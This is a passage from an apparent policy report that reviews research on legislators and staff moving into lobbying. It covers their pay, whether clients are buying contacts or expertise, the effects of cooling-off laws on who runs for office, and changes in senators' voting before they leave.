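Lazarus and colleagues tested which House members went on to register as lobbyists, allowing for age, party, seniority, ideology and year of departure. The odds were about 2.6 times as high for a committee chair, and about 3.6 times as high for a party leader, as for a similar member without a special post. If an ordinary member had a 20% chance, a chair would have had about a 39% chance and a leader about 47%. Seats on Ways and Means (35%) and Appropriations (32%) also raised the chance.

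Parties are slightly more likely to give these posts to members who raise a lot of money. Fundraising may therefore help a member win a better committee seat and later make her more valuable to a lobbying firm.

Formal posts mattered less in the Senate, where only party leaders were clearly more likely to register as lobbyists. Lazarus and colleagues suggest this is because every senator has some power to delay bills and nominations, so employers have less reason to favor chairs. The Senate sample is also much smaller, which makes real differences harder to detect.

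Losing an election made no clear difference to whether members of either chamber became lobbyists. Republican senators became lobbyists more often than Democratic ones, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for other factors. The Fulcrum (2019) reports that OpenSecrets found at least 176 former members who had gone into lobbying or similar work since 2011, split about evenly between the parties.

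Findings on ideology are less consistent. Lazarus and colleagues had expected moderates to be more attractive to employers because they know people in both parties. Instead, they found that House members further from the centre were more likely to become lobbyists, except for the most extreme quarter. Fisman and colleagues found that moderate state legislators were more likely to become lobbyists, including within each party. Legislators who became lobbyists were also more likely to have an advanced degree and to have attended a selective university.

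Legislative leaders also become lobbyists in Pennsylvania, where at least 48 former state legislators are registered to lobby (Caruso and White, 2026, *Dozens of former Pa. lawmakers are now registered to lobby*). Jake Corman, who led the state Senate, and Stan Saylor, who chaired the House's budget committee, work at the same firm, whose clients include Uber and CVS Health. Joe Scarnati, another former Senate leader, has his own firm and represents Amazon and Comcast. A third of the lobbyists in Lazarus and colleagues' study of former members of Congress also started their own firm at some point.

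Some people leave powerful posts without becoming lobbyists. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee until January 2025, went home to Spokane and founded an institute that teaches people about the Constitution. Allen Kukovich, a former Pennsylvania legislator, received offers from lobbying firms but never followed them up.

Far more lobbyists are former congressional staff than former legislators. In data on lobbying firms from 1998 to 2008, about 23% of lobbyists were former congressional staff and about 3% were former members. In *Congress and State Legislatures 2025 in Review*, the political data company LegiStorm counted 755 former congressional employees who registered as lobbyists in 2025, over 45% more than the year before. Some of them had helped members prepare for hearings and draft bills, so Congress lost experience that lobbyists gained.

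### What former legislators earn

Members of Congress earn $174,000 a year. *Members of Congress Take Lobbyist Jobs Paying as Much as $4 Million*, by the journalist Lee Fang, reports far higher salaries for some who leave. Billy Tauzin of Louisiana, the chief architect of a 2003 law that barred Medicare from negotiating drug prices, left Congress to run the drug companies' trade association for $2 million a year. In 2010, his final year there, he earned more than $11 million.

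The public usually learns such figures by accident. Evan Bayh did not seek re-election to the Senate in 2010 and joined several corporate boards after leaving. When he ran for the Senate again in 2016, he had to disclose his income, which was more than $6 million over 2015 and 2016 and would probably have stayed private if he had not run. Draca's list of unregistered former members at lobbying firms includes Bayh, so a count of registered lobbyists would have missed one of the best-paid people to leave the Senate.

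Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2010), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, give a better idea of the usual range than these extreme cases. They divided the value of each lobbying contract among the people who worked on it. Between 1998 and 2008, former members of Congress brought in about $340,000 a year each, no more than former staff, who brought in about $350,000. Lobbyists without government experience brought in $170,000. These figures are revenue rather than pay, but they are close to the salaries that newspapers reported at the time for well-connected former staff.

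Former politicians also earn money from corporate board seats, which take up less time. Egerod, writing in ProMarket, describes research by Maxwell Palmer and Benjamin Schneer on former senators and governors. Holding high office made a politician much more likely to sit on a corporate board later, and the average former legislator earned about $200,000 a year from this part-time work. Board members don't have to register as lobbyists, so the rates above exclude these jobs too.

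We can't easily tell how much of this income comes from having held office, because people who win elections might have earned a lot anyway. To address this, the political scientists Andrew Eggers and Jens Hainmueller compared the wealth that British members of Parliament left when they died with that of candidates who had narrowly lost. Candidates separated by only a few hundred votes should be alike on average, except that one group served. Serving almost doubled the wealth of Conservative MPs and had no detectable effect on that of Labour MPs. It also more than tripled a Conservative's chance of later becoming a director of a listed company, which accounts for a good part of the extra wealth.

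British MPs are allowed to hold outside jobs, so they earned some of that money while in office. The politicians in the study also sat in Parliament decades ago. The result is still the clearest evidence that office itself can make a politician richer, and the difference between the parties suggests that the gain depends on whether companies want to hire the politician.

### Contacts or knowledge

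Former legislators tend to describe what they sell as understanding. Jon Kyl, a former senator from Arizona, told the Washington Post in 2013 that he could give clients his "insights into the people and process on Capitol Hill" while the law still barred him from lobbying. These are two different services. Someone without government experience could learn how a bill moves through a committee, but insight into the people means knowing who will return a call.

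The difference matters for oversight because a lobbyist who sells knowledge may help a committee understand an industry, while one who sells contacts gives clients a hearing that other people with equally good arguments can't get.

Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found a way to separate the value of lobbyists' knowledge from the value of their connections. When a senator leaves office, a former aide who now lobbies knows as much about tax law or Senate procedure as before, but has lost a connection to a sitting senator. If clients were paying only for knowledge, the aide's revenue should hold steady. The researchers followed 233 lobbyists who had worked for a politician who left Congress, 88 of them for senators, and compared them with lobbyists whose former bosses in the same party and chamber had stayed in Congress.

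Lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost 24% of their revenue when that senator left the Senate. The median lobbyist of this kind worked on contracts worth $760,000 a year, so the loss comes to about $182,000. Revenue did not decline before the senator left, but it fell within six months afterward and was still about 20% lower three years later.

The loss also depended on how powerful the politician had been. It was 36% for former aides to members of the Senate Finance Committee, 31% for Senate Appropriations and 35% for House Ways and Means. Former aides to politicians who sat on none of the main tax and spending committees had no measurable loss when those politicians left. The researchers did not look separately at committees that oversee technology companies, so contacts there may be worth less than the headline figure suggests.

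This is strong evidence that clients pay for more than knowledge of policy. But much of what a former aide knows is about the senator, such as what she really thinks or which colleague she trusts. Like access, that knowledge loses its value when the senator leaves office, so the experiment can't show which of the two clients are paying for.

Other studies point the same way. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues describe work by Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi, who used campaign donations to identify which lobbyists had ties to which politicians. When a politician moved to a new committee, lobbyists with ties to him tended to start working on that committee's subjects. A lobbyist valued for knowing health policy would have little reason to take up defence because a friend had changed committees. As the previous section described, donors also follow legislators to new committees.

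Joshua McCrain, who studied the careers of congressional staff, attributes much of former aides' value as lobbyists to their connections, including those with current staff. This suggests that Blanes i Vidal and colleagues underestimated what contacts are worth, because they measured only an aide's link to a former boss, and an aide whose senator has left office may still have dozens of friends in other offices.

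Timothy LaPira and Herschel Thomas used the variety of lobbyists' clients to judge whether they sell expertise or access. A specialist in farm policy should mostly attract farm groups, while someone who sells introductions can work for any industry. LaPira and Thomas found that former staff who had risen through the ranks in Congress had clients from a wider range of industries than other lobbyists did, and concluded that these former staff sell access. But former members of Congress had clients no more varied than those of ordinary lobbyists. The former members may rely more on knowledge of particular subjects than their former aides do, or they may choose clients from industries they already know.

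Many former legislators who become lobbyists work on subjects they handled in office. Aaron Kaufer sponsored a bill to legalise marijuana for adults as a state legislator in Pennsylvania, and his first client as a lobbyist was the cannabis company Cresco Labs. Jim Gregory sat on the committee that oversees gambling, and now represents a maker of gaming machines. When asked about former members who lobby on their old issues, David Mayernik, who has lobbied in the state since 2007, told Caruso and White, "That's why people hire you."

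Lobbyists usually say that their knowledge matters more than their contacts, and early academic research, which relied on surveys of lobbyists, found the same. Lobbyists have an obvious reason to prefer that answer. Cases like Kaufer's and Gregory's fit either explanation, since a former member of the gambling committee knows both the subject and the people who still sit on the committee.

The timing of party control provides weaker evidence that clients pay for contacts. If they do, friends of the party in power should be in greater demand. White found that once Republicans held the presidency and both chambers after the 2000 election, 62% of the Republicans leaving Congress became lobbyists but only 15% of the Democrats did. Two years earlier the Democratic rate had been slightly higher. But the 15% represents 2 of 13 Democrats, and Republican leaders were pressing lobbying firms at the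 time to hire members of their party. Lazarus and colleagues found that belonging to the majority made no difference over the period from 1976 to 2012.

### The case for knowledge

Emery and Faccio (2025) make the main recent argument on the other side in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*. They studied the careers of 420,153 people in senior positions at 12,869 companies. At half the companies, at least one of these people had worked for a federal agency. When a company appointed someone who had left an agency within the past two years, its chance of winning a contract from that agency in a given year was 74% to 87% higher than it had been three or more years before the appointment.

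Emery and Faccio compared two explanations for why companies hire officials. The first is that the jobs repay past favours, as in the bargain account described earlier, and the second is that companies want what the officials bring with them. The findings mostly favoured the second. The officials who brought benefits were not the most powerful ones, who would have had the most favours to give.

Emery and Faccio's results are evidence against the idea that officials do companies favours in exchange for later jobs. They leave open whether companies hire former officials for contacts or expertise, because the study's second explanation, the "knowledge" hypothesis, includes both personal connections and technical knowledge. Fisman and colleagues therefore go too far when they cite the study as an exception to the general finding that former officials are valuable for their connections.

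The study found that companies gained nothing from appointing people who had left an agency more than two years earlier. This fits an explanation based on contacts at least as well as one based on knowledge. Friendships with people in the office fade as those people move on. Technical knowledge also goes out of date, but much of what an official learns about how an agency buys things should last longer than two years. The study covers former agency officials and government contracts, so it provides little direct evidence about former legislators.

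On the evidence so far, contacts account for a substantial part of what clients pay former congressional staff. Researchers know less about former legislators, although the public worries about them most. Former legislators are harder to study because there are fewer of them, and because each has many old colleagues rather than one old boss whose departure from Congress can be used to test how much the contact was worth.

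### What clients and employers gain

Lobbyists for foreign governments have to report whom they contact, so their reports give an unusually detailed view of what a former chairman does for his fee. Bob Livingston, who had chaired the House Appropriations Committee, left Congress in 1999 and started a lobbying firm within a week. The firm took in $1.1 million in its first year, although he could not yet lobby his former colleagues himself. Former members in that position can still organise a campaign and tell other lobbyists whom to contact and what to say, as Craig Holman of Public Citizen explains in Bloomberg Government's *Former Members Trade Capitol Perks for Lucrative Influence Jobs*.

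Turkey became one of Livingston's largest clients and paid the firm $1.8 million in 2003. That spring the House considered an amendment to remove $1 billion in aid to Turkey from a spending bill. Livingston and his staff contacted the committee he had once chaired, several other committees, the Speaker's foreign policy adviser and aides to the vice-president. He also took the Turkish ambassador to the Capitol. The House rejected the amendment by 315 votes to 110, a margin so wide that Turkey would probably have kept the money without him.

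A second case is more suggestive. In July 2004 Adam Schiff, a Democrat from California, proposed an amendment, opposed by Turkey, that would have put the House on record as recognising the Armenian genocide. Livingston's firm contacted members or staff in 20 House offices in two days, but the amendment passed. The next day Livingston contacted the offices of the Speaker and the majority leader. At about the same time, the Republican leaders announced that the amendment would die in negotiations with the Senate. They may have opposed it already, given Turkey's importance as an ally. But a lobbyist who loses a vote can still ask the leaders to undo it, and few people without Livingston's past could reach them so quickly.

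Studies of many organisations suggest that hiring former officials helps, although none establishes why. According to Fisman and colleagues, Egerod (2023) found that American companies that employ former members of Congress get more favourable treatment from regulators and on their taxes. Lazarus and colleagues cite a broad survey of policy fights in which campaigns that hired former officials were more likely to succeed. They also cite their own finding that universities that hired former officials as lobbyists were more likely to win earmarks (money Congress sets aside for particular projects) than universities that lobbied without them.

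A problem with these comparisons is that a company expecting a tax dispute or a large contract has more reason to hire a former official, and it might have done well without one. Emery and Faccio found that companies were already 75% more likely to win a contract in the year before the former official joined, so some of them probably hired in response to business they had won or expected to win. The researchers compared each company's record with one agency against its record with others, which rules out explanations such as general growth but not the company's plans for that particular agency.

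Investors also seem to value having a future employee in the Senate. Egerod found that the shares of companies that later hired senators rose in the days after those senators, while still in office, sponsored new bills. The rise shows that investors expected the bills to help the companies, but not that the senators wrote them for that purpose. A bill that favours a whole industry would also raise the shares of the company that later hired its sponsor.

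The public sometimes shares in the gains. Emery and Faccio cite research that found financial companies became less risky after hiring a former financial regulator, partly because they managed their risks more carefully. But in their own study, companies were more than twice as likely to renegotiate their government contracts after appointing a former official, and the price increases in those renegotiations were 24% larger. This happened mainly with simple contracts, where unforeseen difficulties are a less convincing excuse.

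Former legislators can also help companies prepare for congressional hearings. When the law firm Baker Donelson hired Barbara Comstock, a Virginia Republican who lost her House seat in 2018, it advertised her advice for clients in "high-stakes oversight hearings" and her experience in technology and cybersecurity. A witness who has practised with a former member will be better prepared, and may also be better at avoiding awkward questions. Researchers have measured the effect of such hires on contracts, taxes and share prices, but have paid far less attention to whether companies that hire former members give committees more or less informative answers.

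## How the prospect of lobbying pay affects who runs and who stays

The prospect of high pay as a lobbyist may draw people into politics and later tempt them to leave. A law that requires former politicians to wait before lobbying should make people less likely to run and incumbents less likely to leave, so researchers can use such laws to estimate how much the prospect of lobbying pay affects these decisions.

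### A model of the decision to run

Fisman and colleagues model the decisions to run for office and to stay in it over three periods, each roughly a term of office. A legislator receives a salary, w, and a non-monetary reward, i, such as the satisfaction of passing laws she believes in. Ordinary private work pays q, which is higher for abler people. Lobbying pays L and is open only to former legislators. A candidate who loses returns to private work for good, and a legislator who runs for re-election always wins.

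If w + i is greater than L, the legislator never wants to lobby. She runs if office is worth more to her than private work, and she stays for all three periods. If L is greater, she serves one period and lobbies for the other two. Fisman and colleagues call this person money-focused. She runs if her average reward over the three periods is more than her private pay:

(w + i)/3 + 2L/3 > q

Now suppose the state bans lobbying for one period after a legislator leaves. The money-focused person fills that period with private work, so she receives w + i, then q, then L. She compares this with 3q, which she would earn if she never ran. Subtracting q from both sides and dividing by two gives a new condition:

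(w + i)/2 + L/2 > q

Lobbying now makes up half of the average instead of two thirds, so fewer people meet the condition. Neither formula includes the chance of winning, because a losing candidate earns the same as if she had not run.

Suppose that lobbying pays $250,000 per period. A tax lawyer with no strong political views values a period in office at $100,000 (w + i) and earns $190,000 per period in private work. Without a ban, she runs, because one term followed by lobbying gives her $600,000 over three periods, compared with $570,000 if she stays in her practice. With a ban, running would give her only $540,000, so she stays out of politics.

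A civil rights lawyer earns the same 190 but cares much more about legislation, so office is worth 260 to her, which is more than lobbying would pay. She runs and stays in office with or without the ban.

Suppose a school principal earns 120 a term and values each term in office at 200. Without a ban, he serves one term and then lobbies, for a total of 700. With a ban, he would get 570 by leaving after one term and 600 by staying for all three, so he still runs but stays in office for all three terms.

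The ban deters only a narrow group. Among people who value office at 100, it deters those whose private pay is between 175 and 200. Among those who value office at 200, the range shrinks to between 225 and 233, and at 250 the ban deters nobody. The people who drop out therefore already have good jobs and are not strongly attached to politics. Fisman and colleagues expect most of them to be moderates, because people with strong views have more to lose if somebody else writes the laws. The effect on average ability is harder to predict, since very able people with strong views still run.

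The model leaves out campaign costs. If running is expensive, a ban that reduces the number of candidates also improves each remaining candidate's chances, which should bring some people back. The model also keeps lobbying pay fixed. According to *The declining value of revolving door lobbyists* (2020), former members' connections lose value as new legislators arrive. A ban that slows turnover could therefore make those connections last longer and raise lobbying pay after the waiting period.

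### What happened when states delayed lobbying

By 2022, 39 states had passed laws requiring former legislators to wait through a cooling-off period before they could lobby, and 82% of these periods lasted one year. Fisman and colleagues collected the results of state legislative elections from 1968 to 2022. Their main difference-in-differences estimate covers the 18 states that passed their laws in 1998 or later, because those states had held enough elections beforehand to show whether they were already trending differently.

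In the same decades, other states were introducing term limits, which force legislators out after a set number of years. The last column of the table shows Fisman and colleagues' estimates after allowing for this.

| Outcome per race | Average before the laws | Change after the laws | Change, allowing for term limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| New candidates | 0.92 | −0.14 | −0.08 (unclear) |
| Incumbent seeks re-election | 78% | +3.7 points | +1.2 points (unclear) |
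| Incumbent runs and wins | 73% | +4.4 points | +1.6 points (unclear) |
| Only one candidate | 31% | +9.4 points | +7.0 points |

For every 1,000 races, the main estimates imply about 140 fewer new candidates and 94 more uncontested races. Decisions to run and to seek re-election both moved in the direction that the model predicts, but the evidence on re-election is weak. Even in the main estimate, a change that large would appear by chance nearly one time in ten if the laws had no effect. Once Fisman and colleagues allowed for term limits, the re-election estimate fell by two thirds and could easily be zero. The drop in new candidates also became uncertain, while the rise in uncontested races held up well.

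Legislators do not pass these laws at random, either. In 8 states they were responding to a scandal, and in 17 the law was part of a wider package of ethics rules. A scandal might by itself put people off politics. Fisman and colleagues reply that a scandal, or a stricter rule on gifts and disclosure, should make incumbents more likely to leave, whereas they found incumbents staying. This is a good argument, but it relies on the re-election result, the one result that almost vanishes when they allow for term limits. More reassuringly, their estimates did not differ clearly between states that had a scandal or a package of reforms and states that had neither.

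The effects were larger in states with well-paid, full-time legislatures. The model does not predict this, since a good salary should make a later lobbying job matter less. One explanation is that full-time legislatures attract people who plan a career in politics and cannot keep a law practice or business going on the side. Congress is the best-paid and most demanding American legislature, so a ban there might deter more people than the average state law did. But the state figures cannot simply be applied to Congress, because its members also have far more power, which is a reason to run regardless of their later job prospects.

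### Moderates, independents and able candidates

The number of new candidates fell by 15% overall, but by 46% among those without a party and 37% among moderates. Fisman and colleagues counted candidates as moderate if their donors' records placed them closer to the middle of the legislature than the average candidate. The falls among Democrats (11%) and Republicans (9%) were small enough to be due to chance.

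Independents account for almost half of the candidates the laws deterred. They make up about 15% of the people who run for state legislatures but only 2% of those who win, so many of the deterred independents would have lost. Voters had fewer candidates to choose from, but the legislators they elected may not have been very different.

The fall among moderates is more serious because it includes moderates within the two main parties. Over many elections, it could leave legislatures more polarised. In the short run, moderate incumbents became somewhat more likely to run again, which works against polarisation. Fisman and colleagues do not estimate the net effect.

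Their findings on ability are mixed. The number of new candidates with an advanced degree fell by 19%, and the number who had attended a selective university fell by 23%, compared with 15% for all new candidates. These estimates are too imprecise to show that the laws deterred able people more than others. The number who later ran for federal office fell by a much larger proportion, but there were so few of them (about one new candidate in every 85 races) that the figure means little.

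The education data are also patchy. Fisman and colleagues gathered biographies through web searches and used ChatGPT to extract people's education and jobs, but they have no record of whether 38% of candidates had a degree. When they checked 100 people by hand, the ages matched for all 45 whose age they could find. The process supplied a wrong age for 16 of the other 55.

### Better-educated mayors in Italy

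A 2013 Italian law, studied in *Jumping Without Parachutes* (Gamalerio and Trombetta, 2025), had the opposite effect on education. The law applies only in towns with more than 15,000 people, where mayors and councillors must wait one or two years after leaving office before they can run a state-owned company or take a senior post in the regional bureaucracy.

Towns above that line already elected mayors in two rounds and towns below it in one, so Gamalerio and Trombetta compared the gap between towns just above and just below the line before 2013 with the gap afterwards. The average education of candidates for mayor rose by about 2.1 years more in the towns that the law covered, and that of elected mayors by 2.3 years. The plausible range is wide, from under half a year to almost four years for candidates.

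Gamalerio and Trombetta argue that the jobs matter most to people with poor alternatives. Suppose a post at the town's water company pays €80,000. A mayor who would otherwise earn €40,000 loses €40,000 for each year he has to wait, while a surgeon who earns €120,000 loses nothing, because she never wanted the post. The law therefore discourages people like the mayor from running, but not people like the surgeon. Lobbying firms in American states, by contrast, tend to hire people with good degrees. When Gamalerio and Trombetta adjusted their model to give the jobs mainly to abler politicians, a waiting period lowered the quality of candidates, as Fisman and colleagues' model predicts for the United States. A cooling-off period can therefore improve or worsen the field of candidates, depending on who gets the jobs it delays.

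One weakness of the Italian estimate is that almost half of the measured effect comes from towns where the law did not apply. Candidates' education rose by about 1.2 years in towns just above the line and fell by about 1 year in towns just below it. The Five Star Movement, a new party that did best in the larger towns, grew rapidly at about the same time and could have explained this pattern. But the result was nearly the same when Gamalerio and Trombetta left out its candidates.

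Jobs running state-owned companies also seem too rare to explain such a large response. Before the law, only about 1% of mayors near the cutoff held one while in office or within a year of leaving. Gamalerio and Trombetta could not observe posts in the bureaucracy or the health service, which the law also covers and which may have mattered more.

Losing office became worse for mayors who had counted on such a post, and this seems to have made some of them more eager to please voters. In towns whose mayors had no degree and were already in office in 2013, income tax revenue fell by about €47 per resident relative to towns without the law. Gamalerio and Trombetta found this drop only where the mayor could run again. The estimated fall in the tax rate itself was too uncertain to confirm that the mayors had deliberately cut taxes.

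### How much a lobbying job adds to the value of office

In *Who Wants to Run?* (2019), the political scientist Andrew Hall argued that polarisation grows when political office loses value, because the people who still want it have the strongest views. A later career in lobbying is only one part of that value, along with salary, influence and freedom from the burdens of campaigning, and it is probably a small part for most state legislators.

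Fisman and colleagues estimate that a state legislator earns $40,000 to $50,000 a year, could earn about $125,000 in other work, and might earn $200,000 to $300,000 as a lobbyist. At $250,000 for lobbying, a future lobbyist who has to wait a year and does other work in the meantime loses roughly $125,000, once. Only about 12% of recent legislators have become lobbyists, so the average loss across all of them is roughly $15,000, or a third of a legislator's annual salary.

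The 15% fall in new candidates looks too large, because in the model a ban deters only people who plan to lobby, and just 7% of recent candidates ever registered as lobbyists. Fisman and colleagues point out that the effect of a ban depends on how likely candidates think they are to get a lobbying job, and politicians may overrate their chances. Many candidates also lose, so they never find out whether a lobbying firm would have hired them. Part of the fall may instead have a different cause. When Fisman and colleagues allowed for term limits, it shrank to about 8%, which is easier to believe. A survey asking candidates what they expect to earn after leaving office would help settle the question.

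They compare their results with studies of politicians' salaries, such as one in which a 50% rise in the pay of Brazilian local legislators increased political competition by 22%. They conclude that their own effects are of similar size or smaller, given the money at stake. But the American candidates responded surprisingly strongly, considering that a pay rise benefits every elected politician every year, while a cooling-off period takes one year's lobbying income from a minority.

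The prospect of lobbying pay should matter more in Congress, where a much larger share of former members become lobbyists. The best evidence on Congress is about members' decisions to leave.

### Senators who leave when lobbying pays well

Researchers studying whether high pay draws legislators out of office can see only the jobs that legislators accepted, so a senator who turned down five offers looks the same as one who received none. Egerod (2022), in *The Lure of the Private Sector*, therefore estimated serving senators' prospects from the success of similar senators who had already left. If former senators with a military background start winning bigger lobbying contracts, a serving senator with the same background can expect to earn more as a lobbyist too. She might hear this from former colleagues or Washington headhunters.

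Egerod sorted senators into five groups by their careers before the Senate, and separately into six groups by their committees. For each two-year Congress, he estimated the average size of the lobbying contracts that former senators in each group worked on. He followed 205 people who served in the Senate between 1997 and 2015, of whom 56 left by choice for a job with a company, lobbying firm or other organised interest, including think tanks and universities. He compared the same senator at times when contracts in her group were larger and smaller.

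When the average contract rose by $91,000, a senator's chance of leaving for such a job in any one Congress rose by 3.7 percentage points, which would take it from the average of 4.7% to about 8.4%. The estimate was 2.5 points when Egerod grouped senators by committee instead of career.

A serving senator has little influence over what clients pay her former colleagues, so her own plans are unlikely to have caused the change in contracts. The greater risk is that some outside event affected both. For example, when a party loses its majority, its senators may retire just as demand for its lobbyists changes. Egerod's estimate barely changed when he allowed each party to follow its own course over time. He also found that decisions to retire from work altogether did not respond to contract sizes, which is what we would expect if contracts matter because of the jobs they signal.

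It is less clear that the senators were responding to money. Several lobbyists often share a contract, so Egerod also estimated each lobbyist's share from their past earnings, which is closer to what a former senator actually earns. On this measure, the effect fell to 2.3 points and could have been chance when he grouped senators by career, but it remained clear when he grouped them by committee. Egerod suggests that large contracts also mean prestigious and interesting work, which may attract people who are already rich. The total value of a group's contracts did not predict departures, perhaps because many small contracts can add up to a large total without making the work secure or attractive.

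### The pension test

Egerod used the congressional pension rules to test whether senators consider what they would lose by leaving. Members with five years' service can draw a full pension at 62, those with 20 years at 50, and those with more than 25 years at any age. A senator close to one of these thresholds has a good reason to stay a little longer, however well lobbying pays.

Senators due for a better pension before the next election did not respond to contract sizes, while those with no further improvement to come responded much more than average. This fits the idea that senators compare the value of staying with the value of leaving. Age may be a simpler explanation for some of the difference, because senators with nothing left to gain from the pension tend to be older and closer to leaving anyway. Egerod found elsewhere that the response was concentrated among senators between their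 late fifties and late seventies.

### Which members respond most

Senators who sponsored few bills responded much more strongly to the prospect of lobbying pay than those who sponsored many. For a senator who had introduced an average of 20 bills per Congress, the $91,000 rise increased the chance of leaving by almost 7 percentage points. At 40 bills the effect was about 3 points, and it gradually disappeared above that. The response was also stronger among senators who concentrated on a narrow range of topics and those whose donors gave larger sums on average.

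Egerod concludes that the revolving door draws policy specialists out of the Senate and leaves generalists behind. This would matter for the oversight of technology, where a senator who has spent ten years on one subject is hard to replace. But the senators who left also scored low on a measure of how far they moved their bills through Congress. They may have been specialists whose expertise the Senate lost, or they may have been less active members. The measures of specialization and legislative progress also overlap, because a senator who sponsors few bills is likely to cover few topics.

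The House results support the main finding. Among 657 members, the same rise in contract size increased the chance of leaving to become a registered lobbyist by 1 to 3.5 percentage points, or roughly 4 to 15 people per Congress. Egerod found no clear difference between specialists and generalists in the House, but the least wealthy members responded most, which could leave the House with wealthier members over time. He calls this evidence preliminary because his wealth data cover only six years, and the pattern was weaker when he grouped members by committee.

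### Campaign money as a reason to stay

Weschle (2019), in *Campaign finance legislation and the supply-side of the revolving door*, argues that looser campaign finance rules make lobbying jobs less attractive to incumbents, because more money is spent on their side and they expect an easier re-election. He tested this using *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court's 2010 decision that companies and unions may spend without limit on elections as long as they act independently of candidates. The ruling overrode restrictions in some states and changed nothing in states that had none. Incumbents in the states where restrictions fell became less likely to leave office to work as lobbyists.

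This result is harder to interpret because the ruling affected all of those states in the same year, and Republicans won control of many state legislatures in November 2010. If that swing was larger in the states that had restricted spending, it could have changed who left and who found lobbying work. The laws that Fisman and colleagues studied came into force over many years, so such a coincidence is less likely in their study.

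Weschle's argument also implies that stricter limits on campaign spending might make legislators less dependent on industry donors while in office, but encourage more of them to leave and work for the same companies. Looser limits would do the reverse. For example, a super PAC that spends heavily on friendly incumbents may keep some in office who would otherwise have become lobbyists.

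## How officials behave before they leave for private jobs

A senator who has decided to leave for a private job may still have a year or two of votes and hearings left, during which she no longer needs voters' approval but may want an employer's. Researchers have looked for the effects of this incentive in the votes of members of Congress, the work of their staff and the decisions of agency officials. Of the bodies they studied closely, only the patent office and the Federal Communications Commission deal mainly with technology. The evidence is strongest for patent examiners, because each makes many similar decisions that researchers can compare.

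### How senators vote in their last two years

In *Voting for a Career*, Egerod followed the 259 people who served in the Senate between 1992 and 2015. He scored each senator's recorded votes in every two-year Congress and measured how far the score lay from the centre in either direction. He then compared senators' final Congress with their own earlier record, allowing for changes that affected the whole Senate and focusing on those who left for companies, lobbying firms and other organised interests.

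In their final Congress, senators who left for private jobs moved between 0.34 and 0.39 points towards the centre, about a sixth of the average distance from it (2.28 points). Egerod estimates that a shift this large would have made Joe Biden about as moderate as Max Baucus of Montana, if Biden had left the Senate for a private job instead of the vice-presidency. Senators who retired from work altogether moved about 0.4 points away from the centre. That estimate is uncertain on its own, but the gap between the two groups is clear.

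Senators who chose to leave for these jobs moved much further, by between 0.95 and 1.2 points. Those who took such jobs after losing an election moved by only about 0.3 points, which could have been chance. Most of the shift came from senators who had not lost an election, which makes it less likely that they became more moderate simply to win votes in a close race.

The shift was also sudden. Egerod found no sign of it in the Congress before a senator's last, so a slow drift towards the centre is an unlikely explanation. But when he adjusted for the position of each senator's party, the average shift was no longer distinguishable from zero, though senators who left by choice still moved by about 0.87 points. Egerod distrusts this adjustment because senators' own votes help to determine their party's position.

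### Courting an industry or a single company

Jack Abramoff, a lobbyist who went to prison after a corruption scandal, said that once he had offered an official a job, "everything that we want, they're gonna do". This is a crude version of the bargain account. To test that account, Egerod used campaign donations to place senators, employers and whole industries on the same left-right scale. Senators who left by choice ended up about 27% closer to the average position of the industry that later hired them, but he found no such movement towards their particular employer.

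This fits the display account, in which a senator advertises herself to many possible employers. The test has a weakness, though, because lobbying firms were by far the most common destination and as a group are close to the centre. A senator who became more moderate for any other reason would also have moved towards the lobbying industry. She might, for example, have wanted to look well connected in both parties. But Egerod measured senators' connections by how often they supported each other's bills, and found that better-connected senators did not vote more moderately.

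Industries far from the political centre provide a better test, but few of them hire senators. Chris Dodd, a Democrat from Connecticut, left the Senate in January 2011 to run the Motion Picture Association, which represents the most liberal industry in Egerod's data. In his final two years Dodd voted 1.75 points to the left of his career average, as the display account predicts. But Democrats also held the presidency and both chambers in those years, and one senator can move left for many reasons. Egerod found no sign that Dodd had worked on legislation specifically for the film industry.

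Judd Gregg, a Republican from New Hampshire, moved the other way. His distance from the centre fell from a peak of 3.1 points to 1.54 in his last two years, and he then became an adviser to Goldman Sachs and a director of ICE, which runs financial exchanges. While his overall voting record was becoming more moderate, he opposed an independent consumer protection agency for financial services and broader oversight of the financial sector.

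A voting score built from hundreds of votes is a poor measure of how a senator treats one industry. It also doesn't capture whether a senator goes easy on witnesses in committee hearings. Egerod did not study hearings or look separately at votes on technology.

### More bills and better business ratings

In his dissertation, which he summarises for ProMarket, Egerod also found that before leaving for private jobs, senators introduced more bills, attracted more co-sponsors for them and worked more closely with members of the other party. They did better on the US Chamber of Commerce's scorecards as well.

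A Democrat who moves towards the centre will usually improve her Chamber score even if she isn't courting business. A Republican who does the same has no such automatic gain, so a rise in both parties would be stronger evidence of courting business than a rise among Democrats alone. Together with the share-price gains of future employers described earlier, the scores suggest that some senators became more useful to business before they left, but not that they did so for a particular company.

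The changes were concentrated among senators who had produced the least legislation. Egerod argues that these senators had the most to prove because they would be the least valuable lobbyists. That fits the display account well, but there may be a simpler explanation. Senators who have introduced very few bills have a lot of room to introduce more, and an unusually low number tends to be followed by one closer to average.

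### A different pattern in the House

Kim (2017), in *Determinants of Post-congressional Lobbying Employment*, studied 135 members who left the House between 1997 and 2004. Of the 64 who retired by choice, 53% took a lobbying job within three years, compared with 38% of the 71 who had lost an election or run for another office.

Kim measured voting with the ratings of Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal group that scores members on votes it considers important. Members who retired were more likely to become lobbyists if, in their last term, they moved away from the middle of the House or introduced fewer bills than in the term before. Last-term changes did not predict who became a lobbyist among members who had been forced out. Those members were more likely to become lobbyists if they had a conservative record or a seat on a powerful committee such as Energy and Commerce.

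Kim interprets the retirees' behaviour as slacking. With no election ahead, they could vote as they pleased and do less work. All the retirees had that freedom, but the future lobbyists used it more than the others. Perhaps the future lobbyists were busy arranging their next jobs, as Kim notes that members commonly negotiate future employment while still in office.

Several differences between the studies could explain why Kim and Egerod disagree:

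- **The job.** Kim counted only lobbying jobs. A member who retired and joined a company's board or a university would be in Kim's comparison group, but Egerod would count the same career as a move to an organised interest.
- **The votes.** Egerod used recorded votes in general and measured distance from the centre of a fixed scale. Kim used a liberal group's selection and measured distance from the middle member of the House, which had a Republican majority throughout. A Democrat who moved left would therefore have moved away from the middle. Kim also found that future lobbyists became less conservative in their last term, which suggests that Democrats may account for much of the pattern.
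- **The chamber.** A single senator can delay bills and nominations, so she has more ways to show an employer what she can do. House members depend more on their leaders for a chance to act.
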